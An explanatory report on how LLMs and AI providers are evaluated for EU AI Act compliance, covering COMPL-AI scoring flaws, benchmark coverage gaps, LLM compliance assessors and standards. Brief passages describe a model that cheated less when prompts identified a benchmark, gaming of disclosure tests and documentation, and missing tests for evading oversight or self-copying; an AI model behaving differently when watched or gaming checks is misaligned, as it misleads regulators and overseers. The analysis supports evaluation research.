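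Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, tried to close this gap for LLMs. They derived measurable technical requirements from the articles of the EU AI Act, matched public benchmarks to as many requirements as they could, and scored 12 models. The researchers came from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss startup LatticeFlow AI. They state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software for the Act and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding.

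### From the Act to eighteen requirements

The Act's preamble refers to a set of ethical principles for AI, and COMPL-AI uses six of them as headings. Guldimann and colleagues searched the articles for duties that concern the model itself, then restated each duty in terms that LLM researchers already use. They arrived at eighteen requirements, twelve of which have benchmarks.

| Principle | Requirements with benchmarks | Requirements without |
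|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | – | – |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability; cyberattack resilience | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data suitability; no copyright infringement; user privacy | – |
| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations; interpretability; disclosure of AI presence; traceability | Explainability; summary of risks; summary of evaluations; general description |
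| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias; absence of discrimination | – |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content and toxicity | Environmental impact |

Human oversight has no requirements of its own because it depends on the people and procedures around a model. Corrigibility and explainability have no benchmarks because researchers have not agreed on how to measure either in an LLM. Developers fill in forms for the general description and environmental impact, and the two summaries repeat results from other tests.

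Turning the EU AI Act's requirements into benchmark scores loses some of their meaning. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. COMPL-AI instead checks whether a model continues passages from copyrighted books almost word for word, so a developer with no policy could get a perfect score.

Corrigibility matches the legal text even less closely. Article 7 lists factors for deciding which uses of AI count as high-risk. One is how easily people can correct or reverse the *outcome* of using a system, which is different from whether they can correct the model. For example, an employer can easily reconsider a rejected application even if the LLM that scored it is hard to fix.

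Someone also has to decide which duties apply to a system. COMPL-AI marks each requirement as applying to high-risk systems, general-purpose models or both, but users must classify their own systems. Software can misclassify a system. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o classified a system as prohibited, while GPT-5 correctly classified it as high-risk.

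### From Article 15 to a score

The robustness requirement comes mainly from Article 15, which also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 55 adds adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models. From these provisions, Guldimann and colleagues concluded that a robust LLM should ignore harmless changes to its input, notice important ones and avoid contradicting itself. They chose five tests:

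| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU robustness | Answer exam questions despite typos, dialect and other harmless changes | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| BoolQ contrast set | Answer a yes-or-no question after a small edit reverses the right answer | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| IMDB contrast set | Judge whether a text is positive or negative after an edit reverses it | 0.99 | 0.12 |
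| Monotonicity checks | Forecast a quantity that can move in only one direction | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Self-check consistency | Restate its own claims without contradicting them | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| **Average** | | **0.90** | **0.53** |

For the MMLU test, COMPL-AI takes 500 multiple-choice questions and alters them in ten ways. The score for each kind of change is

min(1, accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it)

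A model that gets 80 percent of the original questions right and 76 percent of the altered ones scores 0.95. For the monotonicity checks, the model forecasts quantities such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by each of five future dates. That number cannot fall, so the forecasts should rise with the dates. The score is (1 + ρ) ÷ 2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the dates. Forecasts in perfect order score 1, and forecasts with no pattern score 0.5 on average.

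COMPL-AI then averages the scores twice more, first within each principle and then across principles. GPT-4 Turbo's scores of 0.90 for robustness and 0.77 for cyberattack resilience average to 0.83 for technical robustness and safety. Its average over the five principles that have scores is 0.84.

Each step is easy to follow, but the resulting score is hard to interpret. A model that guessed every answer at random would score close to 1 on the MMLU test, because typos don't affect how often guesses are right, and about 0.5 on the two contrast sets and the monotonicity checks. Its average on those four tests would be a little over 0.6, which is higher than Mistral-7B's 0.49 and the averages of two of Meta's small Llama 2 models.

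Mistral-7B probably did so badly on the contrast sets because of how COMPL-AI presents them. The BoolQ prompt shows the original question with its correct answer, followed by the edited question, whose correct answer is always the opposite. A model can therefore score 0 by repeating the answer it was just shown, or 1 by always giving the opposite answer, regardless of the text.

Article 15 also applies to the whole hiring system, but COMPL-AI tests only the LLM. The score therefore doesn't reflect anything the vendor does to a résumé before the LLM reads it, such as correcting grammar or losing a column of text.

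### What the scores showed

The overall scores of the 12 models ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. Small models were generally the least robust. No model scored above 0.63 on absence of discrimination, while all scored at least 0.96 on harmful content. Models that scored well on capabilities did not always score well elsewhere. Qwen1.5-72B, for example, had the fifth-highest score for capabilities but the lowest for interpretability and for absence of discrimination.

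Three of the twelve benchmarked requirements showed no differences between models. The researchers could not test training data because no developer had given them access to it. Every model got 0 for traceability, since none came with a built-in watermark to identify its text. Every model got 1 for user privacy, on a test that gives the model a person's name from a public text collection and checks whether it produces that person's email address. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that this test makes unrealistic assumptions about what the models have seen and is largely ineffective.

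They also concluded that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, mainly because the developers had published too little about their training and data, not because the models scored poorly. The researchers concede that developers might be able to show regulators more than they show the public, so the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody could have confirmed compliance from public information.

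INSAIT (2024) announced the public release of COMPL-AI on October 16, 2024, and a leaderboard appeared the same day. BusinessWorld's *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* reported that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged 0.75 or above. The leaderboard was hosted on Hugging Face under the title "EU AI Act Compliance Leaderboard", which readers could easily mistake for an official assessment, though the researchers say it is not one. LatticeFlow AI later tested two small DeepSeek models, which ranked lowest on the leaderboard for cybersecurity and below average for bias but did well on toxicity.

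The files in LatticeFlow's *compl-ai-board* show that by September 2025 nobody had added results for nine months. In March 2026, *COMPL-AI*, the project's main page from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, described a rebuild in progress, with harder tests and new ways of scoring some of the old ones. It warned readers not to compare old and new scores directly, even on the same benchmark. The new list had 27 benchmarks but none for privacy, copyright, training data or watermarking, so the suite then covered less of the original framework than the 2024 version had.

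### What averaging hides

Suppose an LLM scores 0.95 for robustness, 0.90 for privacy and 0.40 for absence of discrimination. The average is 0.75, and an employer who saw only that number would not learn that the model did worst on the property that matters most for hiring.

The same problem occurs with real scores. Yi-34B averaged 0.75 across the principles in the 2024 results, but scored only 0.36 for disclosure of AI presence. That test consists of 74 differently worded questions about whether the model is human, and Yi-34B correctly denied being human in only about 27 of its answers. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and good scores for privacy and toxicity do not help satisfy that duty.

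Averages within a requirement can be just as misleading, because they can make a model look mediocre when it did very well on one test and very badly on another. Mistral-7B's score of 0.51 for absence of discrimination is the average of a perfect 1.00 on whether a person's sex affected its guesses about their income and 0.02 on whether it gave similar recommendations to people from different groups.

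Missing tests also distort comparisons. Claude 3 Opus appears clearly less robust than GPT-4 Turbo, with a score of 0.81 against 0.90, but the researchers could run only two of the five robustness tests on Claude. On those two tests, Claude averages 0.815 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.825, so nearly all of the gap comes from the three tests missing from Claude's score.

The models' ranking depends on how their scores are averaged. Yi-34B beats Mixtral-8x7B by 0.75 to 0.74 when every principle has equal weight, but Mixtral leads by 0.69 to 0.68 when every requirement does.

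Guldimann and colleagues defend simple averaging by arguing that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. That is a good reason to weight the requirements equally, but it doesn't justify letting a high score on one make up for a low score on another. A company has to meet all the duties that apply to it, so the lowest score would match the law more closely than the average. However, the lowest score would have been useless for comparing these models, since all 12 got 0 for traceability.

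Publishing the separate scores and the tests behind them is more informative than publishing a single aggregate score. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that an aggregate score like COMPL-AI's is too coarse for anyone who has to repair a violation. If a training dataset breaks the rules, that person needs to know which dataset it is and which provision it violates. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking individual scores for red flags before deployment. It also acknowledges a weakness in its own method, which ranks models by how many benchmarks they win and so counts a lead of 0.1 percentage points as much as a lead of 20.

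*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas uses when reviewing LLMs for deployment. The dashboard tests models against COMPL-AI's measurable requirements, and a reviewer can open any score to see the tests and some of the model's answers. In a small study, ten employees, mostly research staff, answered questions about an evaluation in 30 seconds on average with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files. But grouping the benchmarks by requirement made it harder for participants to see how much the tests covered.

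The dashboard still has a headline score, the Trust Factor, which weights cyberattack resilience at 35 percent, toxicity at 25 percent, and privacy and robustness at 20 percent each. If a bank applied these weights to the 2024 COMPL-AI scores, toxicity and privacy alone would give every model at least 44 points out of 100. Quériaux and colleagues describe the Trust Factor as an aid to navigation and not a verdict, and it is only safe to use it that way.

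### What score is high enough?

Even a perfect measurement of robustness would not show whether a model is robust enough to comply with the law. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn their scores into conclusions about compliance until someone sets concrete standards. They call on standards writers to define what each requirement means, how to test it and how to interpret the result.

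For now, users set their own thresholds. The BNP Paribas dashboard divides scores into bands at 0.40 and 0.70, and Quériaux and colleagues state that these limits are policy choices and do not come from the Act. Another bank could choose 0.60 and 0.85 and reach different verdicts from the same evidence.

Comparing a score with a threshold also requires enough data. When someone in a review at BNP Paribas asked where a score of 0.50 for disclosure of AI presence had come from, an engineer had to search a 209-line log to find the ten answers it was based on. If the model got five of ten questions right, its true rate of correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent, so it could have belonged in any of the dashboard's three bands.

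The four-fifths rule sets a threshold, so two auditors with the same data will agree on whether a tool passes, but failing does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. To set a threshold for robustness under the AI Act, a regulator would also have to choose the test and perhaps set different minimums for different uses, since a level appropriate for a tool that suggests job titles may be far too low for one that rejects applicants.

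Some requirements do not suit a numerical threshold. Australia's financial regulator expects accountability, auditability and human oversight from institutions that use AI, and *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* notes that benchmark scores measure none of these. A model can also do well on general questions about regulation and still get a local legal definition wrong.

The problem remains when software makes the judgment. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes software that monitors an LLM's compliance with checklists of yes-or-no questions. The researcher who wrote the questions based them on regulatory texts but had no outside experts check them, and acknowledges that experts might dispute them. Agreement rates for the automated judgments were only 50 to 80 percent. The paper therefore calls the output a statistical estimate, not a legal determination, and advises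 against using it to replace a formal legal audit when the stakes are high.

### Grading a model against other models

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, avoided the question of legal thresholds when it designed AILuminate, a safety benchmark released in December 2024. Its prompts cover twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate, privacy violations and self-harm. MLCommons published some of the prompts for practice and keeps the rest hidden for official tests. It uses software to estimate what share of a model's answers are unsafe.

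Most of AILuminate's five grades depend on how the model compares with a set of reference models. A "Good" model gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference models. If they give unsafe answers to 4 percent of the prompts, a model that does so for 2 to 6 percent is "Good". The top grade requires fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand, regardless of how the reference models do.

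These grades are easier to interpret than a COMPL-AI score of 0.75, because a buyer knows what the model is better or worse than. But if the reference models fall short of the law, a model with a "Good" grade may fall short too. AILuminate tests what a chatbot writes, not whether it treats people equally or its developer keeps proper records, so the résumé vendor would need other evidence on both.

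Hiding the prompts prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking them for mistakes. By contrast, anyone can inspect COMPL-AI's BoolQ test and notice that always giving the opposite answer earns full marks.

### Which risks do the questions cover?

A benchmark suite can also completely miss a risk that the law covers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looks for such gaps by comparing widely used benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (tendencies in a model's behavior) that bear on large-scale risks.

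The researchers reviewed the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They picked five that seemed relevant to the Code and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together the six contained 194,955 questions.

Human experts labelled 597 of the questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tested. Prandi and colleagues then compared three LLMs with the experts, using Cohen's kappa:

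κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges agree on 90 percent of cases and would agree on 50 percent by chance, κ is 0.8. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a κ of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so it labelled the whole collection.

By its count, 104,640 questions tested a tendency to hallucinate, 56,249 tested discriminatory bias and 36,258 tested reliability. Only 31 tested the ability to carry out cyberattacks, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 tested autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. None tested whether it would collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.

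The Code names four main risks but doesn't link them to specific capabilities, so the researchers made the links themselves.

| Risk | Share of questions with any link to it | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.8% | 31 |
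| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight |

The 88.2 percent figure for manipulation greatly overstates how well the benchmarks cover it. The figure includes every question about hallucination and bias, most of which have little to do with deception. Only 642 questions, 0.3 percent of the collection, directly test manipulation. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions linked to loss of control fall under "misalignment with human intent", and Prandi and colleagues found that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

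Some of the labels are doubtful. The LLM judge classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly the same number as testing hallucination. The exam consists of expert-written academic questions, so it seems more likely that the judge routinely gave hard questions the same group of labels than that three quarters of the exam tested harmful intentions. Those labels account for more than half of the questions linked to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

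MMLU, the largest benchmark in the collection, also distorts the totals. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in it, but the test itself has 14,042. The larger figure matches the complete download, which includes almost 100,000 practice questions taken from other tests. Leaving these out would make hallucination much less dominant in the totals but would not add any questions about evading oversight.

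The zeros are therefore the most reliable result, although they apply only to six public question-and-answer benchmarks. Companies do test for loss of control in other ways. Prandi and colleagues knew that companies also commissioned private tests from organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, and by 2026 developers were publishing results on sabotage, sandbox escapes and automated AI research in their system cards. But a company that offered only ordinary benchmark scores as evidence would have shown almost nothing about loss of control.

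### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

A benchmark may have thousands of questions on a requirement and still have poor construct validity. Most of the hallucination questions in *Bench-2-CoP* come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to any factual question counted as a hallucination. But a model can choose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question without making anything up. Prandi and colleagues contrast these questions with TruthfulQA, whose few hundred questions were written to elicit common falsehoods.

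The clearest example is the ability to process several kinds of media. The LLM judge labeled 9,502 questions as testing this ability, 81 percent of all the questions on capabilities. But 6,649 of them come from MMLU, which contains only text. The judge gave a geometry question that describes a diagram in words the same label it would have given a question with an actual picture. A developer could therefore cite thousands of these questions as evidence of the ability without testing its model on any images.

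COMPL-AI measures interpretability by calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A program groups answers by the model's confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 80 percent confident about each of 100 answers and 70 are correct, the gap for that group is 10 points. Calibration helps a recruiter decide how far to trust an applicant's score, but not understand why the applicant got it. Article 13 requires that users can interpret a system's output, which would seem to include understanding the reasons for a score. Guldimann and colleagues call the benchmark a useful signal that misses other parts of the requirement.

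COMPL-AI's developers chose breadth over depth, with only a few benchmarks for each requirement, and they say that the suite inherits the faults of those benchmarks. They hope that exposing the gaps will lead researchers to build better tests. This is a fair defense of COMPL-AI as a research tool, but it gives little support to a company that wants to present the scores as proof of compliance.

### How benchmarks wear out

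A test that works well when it first appears can become less informative as models and their developers change.

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a benchmark's questions without memorization but has memorized the answers to 30 percent of the full set. If the memorized questions are as hard as the rest, its score will be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Prandi and colleagues cite OpenAI's confirmation that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They also cite a study that found signs of memorized test questions in many leading models. COMPL-AI's benchmarks are public, so new models may have trained on them even if no one intended it. Designers can hide questions, as MLCommons does, or replace them regularly.

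Saturation occurs when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. COMPL-AI had this problem from the start. All 12 models scored at least 0.98 on copyright, and their scores for harmful content ranged only from 0.96 to 0.99. Scores this close cannot show which model is better, and if the questions are too easy, high scores do not show that any of the models is safe. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI give saturation and contamination as reasons for rebuilding the suite. They have replaced MMLU with a harder version and added newer tests of science, mathematics and programming. However, most of the replacements measure capabilities, and the tests of bias and discrimination are largely unchanged since 2024.

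Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A developer could raise a model's disclosure score by training it on yes-or-no questions about whether it is human, but the model might still pose as a human in a long conversation. More capable models may also recognize a benchmark without such training. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. A regulator who saw only benchmark scores could therefore judge a model much too favorably.

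High safety scores can also be a by-product of general ability. Prandi and colleagues cite research on "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The 2024 COMPL-AI results fit this pattern for some requirements. Across the 12 models, capability scores correlated at 0.81 with cyberattack resilience and at 0.78 with robustness. The correlation with absence of discrimination was −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. A developer that only makes its models more capable could therefore expect better robustness scores, but not fairer treatment of applicants.

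### Tests closer to the law

Prandi and colleagues propose either one new benchmark designed around the Code of Practice or a collection of specialized ones, including interactive tests of autonomy and deception. They advise regulators to also ask for monitoring of live systems and attempts to break the model's safeguards, rather than depend on benchmarks alone.

A benchmark can also put a model in a situation where some of its choices would be illegal. IT Brief UK reports that a 2026 test called LARA used ten scenarios based on the AI Act and the EU's data protection law. The scenarios covered manipulation, psychological profiling, emotion recognition, misuse of personal data and failures of human oversight. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, acting lawfully in about 54 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for GPT-5.5 and 10 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models now have successors.

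Turning a legal requirement into a score is more direct in LARA than in COMPL-AI, because each LARA scenario is about whether an action is legal. Lawyers may still disagree about particular scenarios, and the scores measure a model's choices without showing whether its developer or a customer has met their legal duties. Ten scenarios would also be far too few to show that a model never breaks the law.

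## Can documents and company controls be scored too?

A résumé vendor could be breaking the EU AI Act even if its tool passed every test of its outputs. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, Article 12 requires the system to keep logs, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee it. To check compliance, auditors read what the provider has written about its system and then look for evidence that it is true. Researchers have made more progress in automating the reading than the search for evidence.

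### LLMs as compliance assessors

Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation that describes how they built and tested the system. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could judge such documents as lawyers do. It cites estimates that a human assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system.

Companies rarely publish this documentation, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write it. The model invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and road traffic. It then wrote 120 excerpts, each about one system and one of five articles of the Act: risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts toward compliance and the rest toward subtle violations.

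One excerpt describes a fictional provider's program that predicts road hazards and was trained mostly on data from wealthy city centers. Outlying districts had about 35 percent of the road network but supplied less than 12 percent of the incident reports, and the program's risk scores for incidents there were 17 percent lower on average. The provider only partly corrected this and put a warning in the manual.

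Six people with legal training rated the excerpts: two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). The hazard program got a 2 and two 3s.

The raters often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. One excerpt about risk management in credit scoring got a 1 and two 5s. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict rater and one unusually lenient one, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. The raters also had no court rulings or finished technical standards to guide them.

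Ten LLMs then did the same task, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the median human score. They used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance)

Because of the squaring, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | κ | Same score as the human median | Higher | Lower |
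|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the human median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The median of three scores is steadier than any one person's, so Gemini's kappa doesn't show that it judges better than a lawyer. But in a separate test of whether models could replace human raters, it was an adequate substitute for all three. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were adequate substitutes for two, and the other seven models for none.

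Scores that are too high matter most to an auditor because they let violations through. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, its average excess fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its scores were further from the human scores overall. Withholding the text of the relevant article lowered its kappa from 0.775 to 0.654, so an auditor who uses an LLM should give it the exact legal text.

### Honest documents and well-written ones

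The instructions for inventing violations called for flaws in the systems themselves, which the documentation was to describe truthfully and without leaving out details, as the hazard program's does. AIReg-Bench therefore measures how well an LLM judges facts that a company has disclosed. It doesn't test whether the LLM would notice that a company had hidden or invented some. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may match the lawyers more closely, but they still can't read facts that the documentation omits.

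Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a better verdict. The résumé vendor could run its draft through an LLM and revise the wording until the score rose, without changing the tool. An audit that scored only documents could even penalize honesty, because a vendor that reported a 17 percent gap might score worse than one that wrote two confident pages about its "comprehensive bias review" and gave no figures.

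Using LLMs to decide what to check is safer. A model can read thousands of pages and list contradictions, gaps and claims that matter to the verdict. The auditor can then test some of those claims, for example by asking for the raw incident reports and recalculating the 12 percent.

### Checking a system throughout its life

Even a truthful document goes out of date when the system changes. Marino and Lane propose "computational compliance", in which one algorithm, the Inspector, repeatedly checks an AI system for violations of the law, and another, the Mechanic, fixes them automatically. If the Inspector found that new training data for the résumé tool had too many errors to comply with Article 10, the Mechanic would clean the data and retrain the model, and the Inspector would check again.

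They set out criteria for judging such algorithms:

| Part | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Information the Inspector receives | Covers everything relevant to the law, is up to date, and can be verified when it comes from another company |
| The Inspector's findings | Accurate, fast, and specific enough for the Mechanic to act on |
| The Mechanic's repairs | Can fix any kind of violation, usually succeed, respect limits on cost and performance, and leave the system ready to use |
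| The whole loop | Runs often enough to catch violations before they do harm, and notices when it is stuck |

Verifying information from other companies, such as the developer of the LLM that the résumé vendor rents, is still an open research problem.

Marino and Lane consider passing a system that breaks the law an especially serious error, so they ask for high precision, the share of passes that are correct. But if violations are rare, precision can be high even when an Inspector misses many of them. Suppose an Inspector makes 100 checks, 10 of which should fail, and passes 88, including 3 of those 10. Its precision is 85 ÷ 88, or 97 percent, but it has missed 30 percent of the violations. Anyone choosing an Inspector needs both figures.

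The Mechanic may edit documentation as well as data and code, so it could pass a weak Inspector's checks by improving the paperwork. Marino and Lane suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector as an outside check, but they note that an outside Inspector might have less access to the system and so give a vaguer diagnosis.

Both the proposal and the benchmark that would test it are still research plans. The benchmark would consist of complete snapshots of AI systems, including their data, weights, code, documents and logs, and experts would label the violations in each. Snapshots would be a much better test than excerpts, because an Inspector could compare a company's claims with its system. But the experts would probably disagree about some labels, as the AIReg-Bench raters did. Marino and Lane acknowledge that real ambiguities in the law would threaten the whole approach.

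### Evidence for the people who approve a release

Someone at the company still has to read the evidence and decide. VERA, the dashboard that BNP Paribas built around the COMPL-AI requirements, also covers the six requirements that have no benchmark. Named reviewers assess explainability and corrigibility using a written rubric. For environmental impact, the software measures the energy each evaluation uses, which is only a small part of a model's total impact. Staff fill in forms for the other three, and VERA labels the answers as statements so that readers don't mistake them for measurements.

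Each evaluation also produces a model card and a digital fingerprint of its results, so a reader can later trace a figure in the file to the run that produced it. This protects against copying errors and outdated figures, but not against poor tests. When Quériaux and colleagues ran VERA on four models, all four got 1.00 for robustness because the software had substituted a simpler check. All four also got 0.728 for privacy, because that test scanned a set of invented bank documents instead of the models' answers. These two scores make up 40 percent of VERA's headline number.

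In the small study of the dashboard, participants answered 42 of 60 questions correctly with VERA and 27 of 60 with the raw files. The improvement was largest when they counted how many requirements fell into each band of scores. The time they saved with VERA was not statistically significant. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Nearly all the study's participants were researchers, so it provides no evidence that VERA helps the compliance and risk staff it was built for. Only five of the nine people who tried to start an evaluation succeeded. The questions tested whether people could find facts, not whether they made better decisions, and none of the four model evaluations contributed to a release decision.

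### What a certificate covers

Companies can also get a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to control its AI work. The certificate covers that system within a stated scope. A certified vendor of résumé-screening software has shown an auditor that it has a process for finding and treating bias, but the certificate is not direct evidence of how the software scores women.

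ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific rules, such as those on the audit team's competence, to the general standard for certifiers of management systems. This should make certificates from different firms more comparable, though they still cover only management systems.

A 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act either. adamleonsmith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, and that the standard is not among the EU's harmonized standards. The European standards bodies write harmonized standards at the European Commission's request to turn legal duties into detailed requirements. In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an auditor can check the requirements one by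 one. An annex matches the requirements to articles of the law.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the listed standard meets the legal duties the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

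The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took effect on October 14 after the Commission listed it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The résumé vendor could use the standard to show that it meets Article 17, but would need other evidence that its tool is accurate and robust enough for Article 15.

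Other standards in the series will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of late 2026 for the key standards and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The delay has already affected the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mentions the delayed standards in its preamble. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the amendment gave providers of hiring tools and other listed high-risk systems 16 more months, until December 2, 2027.

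The presumption of conformity gives the people who draft these standards a lot of influence over what the Act means in practice. On November 27, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the drafters work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### A rule on paper and a rule that works

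Rules about who is responsible for risk are easy to write but hard to verify. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's version of these rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people they assign enough staff, money, information and computing power.

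Suppose an LLM developer's policy says that no model may be released without the approval of its head of risk. An auditor could collect several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The written policy | The company has decided who must approve releases |
| The head of risk's staff, budget and access to test results | That person is able to make an informed decision |
| Approvals matched against the log of actual releases | The company followed the rule for those releases |
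| A trial attempt to release a model without approval | The software enforces the rule |
| A release that the head of risk stopped | The approval can change what happens |

A document review, whether by a lawyer or an LLM, may cover only the first row. For the third row, the auditor should start from the release log, because a release that nobody approved won't appear in a list of approvals. The auditor should also compare the dates, since someone could have signed the approval the day after the release.

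Sampling can also miss failures. If the developer released 40 updates in a year and 4 of them had no approval, an auditor who checks 10 at random has a 30 percent chance of finding none of the 4. Software can easily check all 40 against the approvals and would catch every unapproved update, provided the release log is complete.

The last row is the hardest to interpret. A year without a refusal could mean that every model was ready, or that the head of risk didn't feel able to say no. The auditor could pick the releases with the worst test results, ask the head of risk why each one went ahead, and compare the answers with what the engineers remember.

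## What have past audits and audit laws achieved?

An accurate audit can change nothing if the company ignores it or keeps it private. Researchers have tracked what happened after a few well-known audits and one audit law. The results were uneven and depended at least as much on who could act on the findings as on how well the auditors measured.

### Companies named in public

In May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and in February 2018 they published the results, naming the companies. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits and added programs from Amazon and Kairos, reporting the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

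| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM was the fastest at 66 days. They had received the paper in December 2017, with the company names removed, so they had some time to respond before the press coverage began.

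The gap between the two groups of companies is large, but this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The researchers also picked Amazon because police were using its program, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first audit, which means the audit had affected Kairos too.

Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. These details are better evidence of the audit's effect than the improvement alone. The audit probably at least led the companies to make the repairs sooner.

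The repairs were also narrower than the companies' announcements might suggest. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM's rate was lower because it counted only answers the program gave with more than 99 percent confidence. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

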